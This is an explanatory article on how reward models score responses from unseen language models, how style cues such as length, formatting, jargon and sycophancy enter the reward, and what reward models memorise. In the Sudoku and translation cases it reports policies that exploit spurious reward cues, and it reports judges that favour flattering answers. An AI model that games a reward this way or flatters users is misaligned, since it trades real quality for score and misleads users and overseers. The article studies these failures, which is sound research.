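# How reward models judge responses from language models they were not trained on, and the part played by style

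## What is a reward model, and when is a generator unseen?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to predict which response people would prefer. Developers of chat assistants use it in place of human opinion, which is slow and expensive to collect. They train the reward model on a limited set of human choices, then use it to score as many other responses as they like.

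The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. They then train a reward model on people's choices between responses, since picking the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores. A simpler use, best-of-N selection, leaves the policy unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of N sampled responses. Meta combined these ideas in training the chat model described in *Llama 2* (2023). It first fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring of several sampled answers, and added reinforcement learning in later rounds.

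Either way, the reward model scores text that some language model wrote, and quite often its training data contained nothing by that language model.

### From a prompt to a score

Liu and colleagues describe one comparison from PRISM, a human preference dataset with responses from 21 language models. A user asked, "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, "as of my last update", noted that political positions change, and advised the user to check recent sources. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

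The two responses make up a preference pair, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The language model that wrote a response is its generator. This is a cross-generator pair because Flan-T5-XXL wrote one response and GPT-4 wrote the other. In a same-generator pair, one language model wrote both.

Preference datasets differ in whether they compare responses from one model or several. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reports that the opening turn of a PRISM conversation has 3.75 responses on average, drawn from the pool of 21 models, while later turns have two responses from the same model. In Community, the paper's other dataset, every turn has four responses from one model. Training a reward model on PRISM therefore involves many comparisons between generators, while training one on Community involves none.

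Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small scoring layer. The rest of the network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers called the hidden representation (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA). The scoring layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get the score, r.

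Scores need a link to human choices, and the standard one is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, derives it step by step. Give each response a positive strength p, and let the probability that response 1 beats response 2 be p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Write each strength as p = eʳ, so that r can be any number, and divide top and bottom by the strength of response 1. This gives

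P(response 1 beats response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss for a preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human choice:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the reward model gives GPT-4's answer 2.0 and Flan-T5's answer 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers GPT-4's answer. The user did prefer it, so the loss is 0.31. If the user had picked Flan-T5's answer, "Jacob Zuma", the loss would have been 1.31, because the model gave that choice only a 27% chance. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss. For each pair, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability the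 model gave to the human choice. That is 0.27 here, and it would have been 0.73 if the user had picked the other answer. When the model already ranks a pair correctly, the gradient shrinks as the gap between the scores grows but never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers the loss slightly.

Scores of 7.0 and 6.0 would have given the same 73%, because only the difference counts. Anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels out, so a score is hard to interpret except by comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers chat characters that Meta ran for the public, reports that average scores were a poor guide to which prompts were hard for the model, because they often reflected things like response length and the number of conversation turns.

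### Explicit reward models, implicit reward models and judges

The design above, with a scoring layer on top of the hidden representation, is called an explicit reward model. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is among the papers that use the term. "Reward model" on its own usually means this kind.

An implicit reward model scores a response using a language model's own probabilities instead of a scoring layer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, and the score measures how much training has changed the probability it gives the response: β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where x is the prompt, y the response, π the trained model, π_ref the model before training and β a fixed positive constant. With β at 0.1, a response that has become ten times as probable scores 0.23, and one that has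 become half as probable scores −0.07. Implicit reward models and those with a scoring layer use the same Bradley-Terry loss and can be trained on the same data, but they generalise differently because they rely on different features of a response.

A judge is a language model that takes a question and two responses together and writes a verdict naming the better response. It may write an explanation first. Developers can prompt an ordinary language model to do this or fine-tune one for the job, as Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) did in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*.

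### Ranking accuracy

All of these are usually evaluated by ranking accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half, so a model that ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly, ties on 4 and gets 26 wrong has an accuracy of 72%. Random guessing gets 50% on average, and so does a model that gives every response the same score. A model with accuracy well below 50% ranks more pairs wrongly than correctly. In *Llama 2*'s comparison, the public reward model SteamSHP-XL scored 75.7% on Stanford's preference data and 34.2% on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

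The upper limit on accuracy is less clear. People disagree about which response is better, so a reward model can rarely reach 100%, and the limit depends on how different the two responses are. *Llama 2*'s helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs that annotators had marked "significantly better", and on 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure. Label noise has a similar effect. One reward model in *CharacterFlywheel* scored 60% against a single annotator's choices and 71% on pairs where three annotators agreed.

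If a newer language model writes pairs of responses that are closer in quality, a reward model's accuracy will fall even if it is no worse at judging responses. A drop in accuracy from 72% to 60% between two sets of responses is therefore evidence of a problem only if the sets were about equally hard to rank.

### New prompts, new responses, new generators

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes two things that can change independently between a reward model's training and its use, the distribution of prompts and the source of the responses. In the training pairs, a mixture of language models wrote the responses to each prompt. In use, the policy writes the responses, and the prompts may come from a different distribution.

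New prompts are the simplest case. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. The source texts differed in topic and form, but the annotators came from the same group.

New responses from known generators are a milder change. If GPT-4 answers the South African question again, the wording will differ, but the answer will still be typical of GPT-4. Singh and colleagues built one test from questions in the training data and newly sampled responses from the same generators. A reward model that fails this test has probably memorised particular responses.

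An unseen generator is a language model whose responses were not in the reward model's training data. According to Singh and colleagues, generators differ in ways that include style, capability and the quirks of a model family, so a new generator also changes the kind of answer being judged. They trained judges on responses from older, weaker models such as Gemma-2-9B and tested them on responses from newer, stronger ones such as Gemma-3-12B. Both responses in every pair came from the same generator, so a judge could not succeed simply by recognising the better model.

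By definition, a generator is either seen or unseen, but the consequences of being unseen vary in degree. A lightly fine-tuned successor of a known model is unseen, and so is a model from another company with a different tone and use of bullet points, but there is far less reason to worry about the successor.

Most tests called "out-of-distribution" mix these changes. When a reward model is trained on one public dataset and tested on another, as in the first set of experiments by Lin and colleagues, prompts, generators and annotators may all change at once. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues made an early attempt to separate the effects of prompts and responses in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). They machine-translated the test data for a reward model for English summaries into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy was 72.3% on the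 English originals, 70.3% with only the prompts translated and 65.7% with only the responses translated. Translation is a rough substitute for a new generator, and they tested only one reward model on one task, but the results suggest that changing the responses lowers accuracy more than changing the prompts.

### Why unseen generators are normal

One reason reward models are used on unseen generators is that human comparisons cost money, so developers reuse those that others have published. Meta trained its first Llama 2 reward models on open preference datasets while its own annotators were still working, and about half of the 2.9 million comparisons that *Llama 2* lists come from outside. The team knew that the outside data didn't match its aim of learning what people prefer among Llama 2's own responses, but it found no harm from the data and kept it. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from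 2023, has also stayed in use. Razin and colleagues trained on it in 2025, and Lambert's textbook uses it for the exercise on training a reward model. The responses in such a dataset stay fixed as the language models that people want to score change. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) warns against expecting much from reusing other models' data, after a reward model trained on other models' responses reached an accuracy of only 0.56 on the target model's responses.

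The other reason is that each training update changes how the policy writes. Even if all the reward model's training pairs came from the policy, after enough updates the policy is in effect a different generator. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the policy keeps changing while the reward model stays fixed and its errors grow. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves far from the starting model. This slows the drift but cannot stop it, because the policy has to change to improve. For Llama 2, Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones on the latest version before each new round of tuning.

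*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that even with unlimited data, the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy wrote the training responses. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each response one number, but people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no such set of numbers can represent. The model must then get some comparisons wrong, and fitting it puts the errors on comparisons that are rare in the training data but can be common with a new generator.

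### Spurious features

A spurious feature is a property that correlates with preference in the training data but isn't a reason for it. For example, GPT-4 might often use the phrase "as of my last update", and people might often choose its answers because the facts are right. The phrase would then appear more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and a reward model could lower its loss by slightly raising the score of any response that contains it. This would do little harm on further responses from the same generators, but if another generator put the phrase in front of wrong answers, the reward model would raise the scores of those answers too.

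*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines spurious features separately from the real reasons an answer is good, such as factual accuracy. It assumes that the link between real reasons and quality would hold if someone collected all the data again with different annotators or a different generator, whereas the link between a spurious feature and preference might not.

That paper gives length and formatting as examples of spurious features, but calling length spurious seems too hasty. If a user asks for a one-sentence summary, a five-sentence summary is worse because it is too long. If a user asks how to change a car wheel, the longer answer may be better because it contains a step that the shorter one leaves out, in which case people are choosing it for its completeness, not its length. For the question about South Africa's president, a name is enough, and the extra sentences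 add a caution that some readers will value and others will skip. A fixed penalty on length would help with some of these prompts and do harm on others.

The same problem appears in the instructions that people write for judges. Lambert reproduces the judge prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The prompt tells the judge to consider the "level of detail" of the two responses but not to let their length influence the verdict. More detail usually takes more words, so to follow both instructions, the judge must work out for each question which extra words give the user something they needed.

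## How does a style cue in preference data become part of the reward?

The Bradley-Terry loss falls when the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, whatever property of the text caused the rise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. In logistic regression, any property that helps predict the label gets a weight. A style cue will therefore get a weight if it appears more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones and the other features don't already account for the difference.

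A style cue can correlate with which response is chosen because human or AI annotators like the style. The correlation can also arise because the dataset repeatedly pairs responses from a strong model that uses the style with responses from a weak one that doesn't.

### Human and AI tastes

PRISM gives a fairly direct view of what people like, because participants rated up to four responses to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. They compared responses to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote each one, so that a general preference for GPT-4 would not be mistaken for a preference for long answers. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with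 a rating 1.93 points higher, and in refusals and AI disclaimers with one 2.14 points lower. For comparison, the figure for relevance to the prompt, measured by text similarity, was 3.69 points higher.

These are associations, and a longer answer may contain more of what the user needed. Participants also tended to judge longer answers more factual and informative, which could be because those answers were better or because their length influenced the judgment. In later turns, where both responses came from one model, length was still worth 1.84 points, so these pairs contain the length cue too.

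Other datasets favor longer responses much less. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that in hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, chosen responses are on average only 2.87 words longer than rejected ones. Some of the difference between datasets may come from how carefully people read. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that some users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both responses properly.

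Developers often have a language model choose between the responses instead of a person, as in UltraFeedback, and the model's preferences then enter the data. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judges with two human annotators on 30 pairs of responses, one in markdown and the other in plain prose. The humans picked the markdown response in 57% of their verdicts, and four of the five judges picked it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. With so few verdicts, the human figure could be off by 13 points either way, so chance could explain the smallest of those gaps but probably not the largest.

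Judges also tend to favour their own responses, partly because of style. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), this preference shrank but did not disappear when another model rewrote both responses in the same style, so content may also play a part.

### A strong model against a weak one

A style cue can enter preference data even if no annotator cares about it. Some developers skip annotation and label a stronger model's response as chosen and a weaker model's as rejected. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Intel's orca_dpo_pairs, which takes its chosen responses from GPT-4 and its rejected ones from LLaMA-13B. Any habit that differs between the two models then helps predict the label. When Wang and colleagues built similar pairs with GPT-4o, a linear classifier could separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones by a wide margin.

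Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how much a single habit gives away. Let p_c be the share of the stronger model's responses that have some feature, and p_r the share of the weaker model's. If the two models write independently, a rule that looks only at this feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|,

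where a tie counts as half. Suppose the stronger model uses bold headings in 90% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%. Only the stronger model's response has them in 63% of pairs (0.9 × 0.7), only the weaker model's in 3%, and the remaining 34% are ties. The rule is right 63% + 17% = 80% of the time.

Collecting more prompts does not reduce this, because the gap between the two models stays the same however large the dataset grows. The gap may also not show up in an overall average. If the stronger model uses headings in 80% of maths answers and 20% of coding answers, and the weaker model does the reverse, headings do not predict the label across an even mix of the two subjects. Within each subject, they predict it with 80% accuracy, and a network can easily tell maths from code, so it can learn to treat headings differently in each.

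The gaps are large in practice, though they vary by model family. When Curci and colleagues paired larger and smaller models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 families, the larger model's response was longer in 81% to 87% of response pairs. For OLMo 2 models it was longer in only 44% to 48%, but the responses still differed in formatting. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on answers to school maths problems, using formatting features such as bold text and hash marks but not length. For one pair of OLMo 2 models, it ranked a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair, which they picked as a worst case, it did so 100% of the time.

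Curci and colleagues then trained language models on single-pair data with DPO. The implicit reward ranked the training pairs about 27% more accurately than it did with data from many models and an AI judge, but benchmark results did not improve. A small OLMo 2 model gained 4.80 points on average across benchmarks from the judge-labelled data and lost 0.14 from the single-pair data. These results are consistent with a shortcut through style but do not prove it, because the study did not alter the style cues directly. The formula describes the data, so it applies equally to explicit reward models.

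Drawing the responses from a larger pool of models weakens the cue, because a model with a given habit will sometimes write the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one. In the judge-labelled dataset, the chosen response was longer in only 55% of pairs. But if stronger models generally write longer answers, a larger pool will not remove the correlation between length and preference. Human annotation does not remove such correlations either, because when people choose a model's responses for their facts, those responses also contain its stock phrases. A reward model may even learn to recognise which model wrote a response.

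### A worked example with two features

Suppose that in every training pair one response has the better content and one is in a house style, with bold headings and a friendly opening. These may or may not be the same response. The better content marks the chosen response in 75% of pairs and the house style marks it in 80%, independently of each other. That gives four kinds of pair:

| Better content | House style | Share of pairs |
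|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Chosen | 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% |
| Chosen | Rejected | 0.75 × 0.20 = 15% |
| Rejected | Chosen | 0.25 × 0.80 = 20% |
| Rejected | Rejected | 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% |

Let the reward be a sum, with w_c points for better content and w_s points for the house style. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that the first response wins. When one response has both advantages, it wins 60 times for every 5 it loses, which is odds of 12 to 1. When each response has one advantage, the response in the house style wins 20 times for every 15 it loses, or 4 to 3. So the best-fitting weights satisfy

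w_s + w_c = ln 12
w_s − w_c = ln (4/3).

Adding the two equations and halving gives w_s = ln 4 = 1.39. Subtracting and halving gives w_c = ln 3 = 1.10. Each weight is the log-odds of its feature, since 80 to 20 is 4 to 1 and 75 to 25 is 3 to 1.

The reward therefore favors style over content whenever the two conflict. A plain response with better content scores 1.10, and a worse response in the house style scores 1.39. From these scores, the model predicts only a 57% chance that the worse response wins, which matches how often such responses won in the training pairs. But best-of-N selection between these two would pick the worse one every time.

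The training is working as it should when it gives weight to style, because a reward that uses content alone can reduce the average loss only to 0.56, and adding style lowers it to 0.42. Training on more pairs from the same source would lead to the same weights.

Because the ranking follows style whenever the two responses differ in style, accuracy on such pairs is just the share in which the chosen response has the house style. When both responses share a style, only content separates them. A reward based on content alone scores 75% throughout, provided content is as good a guide to people's choices in each test set as it was in training:

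| Test pairs | Content and style | Content only |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 80% | 75% |
| House style on the chosen response in half of pairs | 50% | 75% |
| House style on the chosen response in 20% of pairs | 20% | 75% |
| Both responses in the same style | 75% | 75% |

The same reward model can thus score anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on the test pairs. On held-out pairs from the training source, the reward that relies on style looks better than the other. On pairs that share a style, as many same-generator pairs do, the two rewards are indistinguishable. The fault shows only when style varies within pairs and no longer predicts preference. That could happen if a new model writes better answers in plain prose and the test compares them with an older model's answers in the house style.

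Style does not affect the ranking as long as all the responses share it, so best-of-N selection from a model that always writes in the house style would choose on content. Reinforcement learning, however, can change the style. A policy that writes plainly would gain 1.39 points by adopting the headings but only 1.10 by improving the content.

Weaker cues can also change which response scores higher. A cue that marks the chosen response in 70% of pairs gets a weight of 0.85, which is too small to overturn the content difference in this example but would decide pairs that are closer in content. Cues also add up, so two independent cues that each mark the chosen response in 65% of pairs, with weights of 0.62 each, together outweigh the content difference.

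A near-perfect test score can also hide a classifier's reliance on a cue. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trained a classifier to recognise valid Sudoku grids and used its estimate as the reward for a model that completes them. They planted 500 invalid grids labelled "valid" among a million training grids. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier was right on 99.3% of held-out grids, but it also accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that they tried. Only one grid in 2,000 ended in 7, so these errors could barely affect the held-out score. During reinforcement learning, the share of the model's grids ending in 7 reached about 85%, and fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. A model that only imitated the grids labelled valid got 74.7% right.

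In the same paper's real translation data, experts marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of error. After reinforcement learning on a reward trained on those marks, more than three-quarters of the model's translations contained an ellipsis.

### Estimating the weights in a real reward model

The weights in the worked example are visible, but a real reward model computes its score from thousands of unlabeled numbers, so researchers have to estimate how much each feature affects the score. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this for hh-rlhf, a dataset of 160,800 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each response for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were "target" features, which the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17, including eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features, which a model might learn by accident.

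They then fitted a linear regression:

reward = α + β₁ × feature₁ + … + β₁₉ × feature₁₉ + error,

where each feature is 1 if the response has it and 0 if it doesn't. The constant α differs from pair to pair and absorbs whatever the two responses share, such as the prompt. Each β, which Revel and colleagues call a feature imprint, is the number of points by which the reward rises when a response has the feature and the others stay the same. Applied to the worked example, the regression would return 1.10 for content and 1.39 for style.

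Imprints were measured in two public reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The first had trained on three earlier datasets, and the second on those three plus hh-rlhf. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, whose scores ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 in the first and 0.81 in the second. The model trained without hh-rlhf therefore already rewarded eloquence, and adding that dataset reduced the effect. A reward model may have learned a style cue from a dataset that its current developers never looked at.

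The second model still gave the rejected response a higher score in 26% of the pairs. The human label may be doubtful in some of these. On pairs that both reward models ranked wrongly, GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs that both ranked correctly. The reward models and GPT-4 Turbo may instead share preferences that the annotators lacked. The regression can't distinguish between these explanations.

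Revel and colleagues also tested style more directly by having a small language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning. The share the second model ranked correctly fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewording made a chosen response less positive in tone, the odds that a correct ranking became a wrong one rose by 13%.

The method's results depend on which features are listed. An unlisted cue gets no β of its own, and its effect shows up in the β values of the listed features that tend to accompany it. The labels are also a weak point because different language models disagreed on some of them.

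### Rewritten pairs and human votes

An imprint of 0.81 for eloquence shows that eloquence raises the score, but people might value it just as much. To find out whether a reward model overvalues a feature, researchers need human judgements of the same change in style. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected them for five features:

- length, in the sense of more words for the same content
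- structure, such as lists in place of prose
- jargon
- sycophancy, or agreeing with and flattering the user
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims with little detail

For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions. It then rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, and rewrote that version again to remove it. Each counterfactual pair consists of the two rewritten versions, so any general effect of rewriting applies to both. Three people voted on each pair, and the majority decided. The vagueness questions needed expertise, so three of the paper's authors voted on those pairs.

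Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model scores the version with more of the feature higher. Miscalibration is the share in which the version the model scores higher differs from the human majority's choice. Both measures are needed. If people preferred the flattering version in half of the pairs and the model scored it higher only in the other half, both would have a skew of 50%, but they would disagree about every pair.

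In tests of four reward models, all trained on a public collection called Skywork, the gap between the models and people depended heavily on the feature. The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the models did not favor jargon overall, but they penalized it much less than people did. The models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. Across the five features, the models went against the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Three judges also differed from people, preferring the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly divided.

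The team then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response had a list format, it was the chosen one in 65.5% of cases. When only one used jargon, it was chosen in 54.4%. Jargon fits the earlier definition of a spurious feature well. Responses with jargon won slightly more often in the training pairs, perhaps because knowledgeable answers use technical terms, but when the rewriting added jargon and little else, people mostly voted against it. Part of the difference may come from the annotators, because Skywork pools several datasets and a separate group voted on the rewritten pairs.

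Averaged over the features, the difference between two rewritten versions correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. A test like this is bound to show some amplification, because when two responses differ only in one cue, any positive weight on that cue makes the model prefer the response with more of it every time. An 80% association in training could therefore produce a skew of 100%. The human figures come from majority votes, which exaggerate in a similar way, so comparing the models with people is more informative than comparing them with their training data. Fine-tuning on extra pairs that penalise a feature lowered the skew, which supports the link between the training data and the skew.

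### When people do prefer the style

Much of this "bias" may simply be what people want. Many readers find a list easier to use than a paragraph, and a reward model that scores lists higher has learned something true about those readers. *compar:IA* reports that the effects of style in its own votes are hard to separate from genuine preference, and that many of them reflect human judgement rather than annotation errors. The PRISM data support this. Chen and colleagues found that participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, while those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. These preferences carried over between conversations, which suggests they are real, and they differed from person to person.

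Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue instead that annotators often have no settled view and form one on the spot from whatever cues are in front of them. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This evidence concerns harm, on which opinions may be less settled than on formatting, but a hurried annotator could vote for the longer answer in the same way.

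Researchers can use counterfactual pairs with human votes to test whether a reward model is biased toward a particular style feature. They change that feature, keep the content as constant as possible, and ask people which version they prefer. If people prefer the changed version as often as the reward model does, and on the same pairs, there is no bias to correct. Structure comes close to passing this test, since the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15% of pairs, but length and jargon fail it.

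The result for length covers only padding, because GPT-4o was told to lengthen the answer and change nothing else. It does not conflict with the higher ratings for long answers in PRISM, where extra words may often have carried extra information. It also does not mean that everyone dislikes padding. The agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues give for length implies a unanimous vote on only about 14 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, and a two-to-one split on the other 75. Even a reward model that matched the majority every time would therefore have chosen the answer that one voter in three rejected on most of the pairs.

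## What do reward models memorise from their training data?

A reward model learns to give weight to a style cue because doing so lowers its loss on many preference pairs. It can also lower its loss on a single pair by memorising which response was chosen. Accuracy on the training data cannot distinguish the two, since both lead the model to score the chosen response higher. Verhoeven and colleagues distinguished them by training the same reward model 25 times on different parts of a dataset and comparing the runs that included a given pair with the runs that left it out.

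### The memory of a single pair

The comparison gives a number called counterfactual memorisation:

counterfactual memorisation = P(human choice, pair in the training data) − P(human choice, pair held out).

Each P is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the human choice, averaged over training runs.

In the question about South Africa's president, the user preferred GPT-4's answer to Flan-T5's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that runs trained on this pair give GPT-4's answer an average probability of winning of 0.92, and runs trained without it give 0.84. Counterfactual memorisation is the difference, 0.08. It is small because the reward model can predict this preference well from what it learned on other pairs. A pair with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.22 would also score 0.08, but the reward model would usually be wrong about that pair, even after training on it. Verhoeven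 and colleagues therefore analyse the two probabilities separately as well as their difference.

The measure goes back to *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), which defined the memorisation of a label as how much less likely a model is to predict it when its example is removed from the training set. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) adapted the definition to text and found low scores for documents with many near-copies in the data, because a model can still learn from the other copies when one is removed.

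The same logic applies to preference pairs. If a reward model learns from thousands of pairs to prefer responses containing a certain phrase, leaving out one of those pairs barely changes the model. Counterfactual memorisation should be low for pairs that follow a general rule, even a bad one, and high for pairs that break it.

Verhoeven and colleagues plot every pair on a map. The horizontal axis is the probability the reward model gives the human choice when the pair was in its training data, and the vertical axis is the probability when the pair was held out. Pairs on the diagonal have no counterfactual memorisation. The extreme case is the bottom right corner, at (1, 0), where the reward model always gets a pair right if it trained on it and never does otherwise.

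Most pairs lie below the diagonal and to the right, with a dense cluster near the top right corner, where the reward model would have been right even without training on them. Pairs with high memorisation are rare. A few pairs lie slightly above the diagonal, as if training on them had done harm, but the paper attributes this to noise.

### Two datasets and 25 training runs

The study used PRISM and Community because both record who wrote the prompts and made the choices. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for PRISM, as described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants chose their own topics, though the instructions steered many of them towards values and controversies. They rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The model they rated highest in the opening turn supplied both responses in every later turn.

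In PRISM, an opening turn with four responses gives six pairs, while a later turn gives one. By a rough count from the published totals, about two-thirds of the dataset's 57,900 pairs compare responses from different models. The rest compare two responses from the same model and are harder to rank because, as Kirk and colleagues found, such responses were more alike and received closer ratings.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment (Community for short) to help developers represent more diverse preferences. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all the responses, with a sampling method meant to make them differ in stance. Users picked the best of four responses, which gives three pairs per turn. Verhoeven and colleagues used the English part, which has 137,000 pairs from about 770 users in India and the United States. Since all the responses come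 from one model, a reward model cannot use the generator's identity to predict which response users preferred.

In each of the 25 runs per dataset, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, first on the chosen responses and then as a reward model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, here 2% of the total. Each pair was in the training data for 20 runs and held out for five.

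The team held out users instead of single pairs, so that a reward model could not learn a person's tastes from some of their choices and use them to predict the rest. This mixes differences between users with differences between pairs, but memorisation varied much more among pairs from the same user than between users.

With only five held-out runs, the results for reward models are more reliable for large groups of pairs than for any one pair. If predictions for a pair typically varied by 0.20 from run to run (an invented figure), the average of five would still be uncertain by about 0.09. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models per dataset, each on a quarter of the documents, so about 300 models had not seen a given document.

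The amount of memorisation also depends on how long training lasts. Held-out accuracy was best after one pass through the data, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community. The team continued for three passes to study memorisation, and accuracy fell to 63% and 69%. A developer who stopped after the first pass would probably see less memorisation. LoRA has the opposite effect to longer training, since earlier studies found that it leads to less memorisation than full fine-tuning at the same level of performance.

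A smaller check on PRISM used a model with 3 billion parameters, also from the Llama 3.2 family, with eight training runs and two held-out runs per pair. It memorised slightly more than the smaller model, predicted held-out pairs about as well, and gave nearly the same ranking of what mattered. The results are therefore less likely to be peculiar to a tiny model, but the reward models that developers use are often far larger than both.

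### From the map to the features

To find out which pairs the reward models memorised, the team used automated tools and language models to annotate each response for 84 features, such as length, vocabulary, emotion, politeness, refusals and sycophancy. For each pair, they took the difference in each feature between the chosen and rejected responses, and added the datasets' own information about generators, users and ratings.

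They then trained a small neural network to predict a pair's position on the map from these differences. On PRISM, the network explained 56% of the variation in the training probability, 52% in the held-out probability and 39% in the difference between them. On Community, the figures were 63%, 38% and 33%.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide each of the network's predictions among the features. The prediction for a pair equals the average prediction plus one contribution, positive or negative, from every feature. The table gives the average size of the contributions from the main groups of features, ignoring their sign. The values can be compared between groups but are not changes in probability. Each column comes from a separate regression, so the last column is not the first minus the second.

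| Dataset and feature group | Pair in training data | Pair held out | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM: generator identity | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| PRISM: strength of the user's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| PRISM: length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| PRISM: compliance, refusals and related behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Community: strength of preference among users | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
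| Community: user background | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Community: length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The paper stresses that the regression shows only associations. A property can be associated with memorisation without the reward model using it. None of the 84 features measures factual accuracy, so if one generator's answers win because they are correct, the regression is likely to attribute those wins to the generator.

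### Strong preferences

A pair's user margin is the gap between the user's ratings of the two responses. If a user rated one response 95 and the other 20, the margin is 75. In PRISM, the probability of the human choice rose with the margin for pairs in the training data. For held-out pairs, the margin made little difference except at the extremes.

Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. They argue that a good reward model would predict clear-cut cases from general rules and memorise only close or controversial ones. In their view, the misallocation happens because widening the score gap on a clear-cut pair is a safe way to lower the Bradley-Terry loss.

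A pair with a large margin was easy for the person who rated it, but not necessarily for the reward model. If it had been easy for the model, the held-out probability would have risen with the margin too, but it stayed flat. More likely, the reward models had not learned what made people strongly prefer one response, and fitted those pairs one by one.

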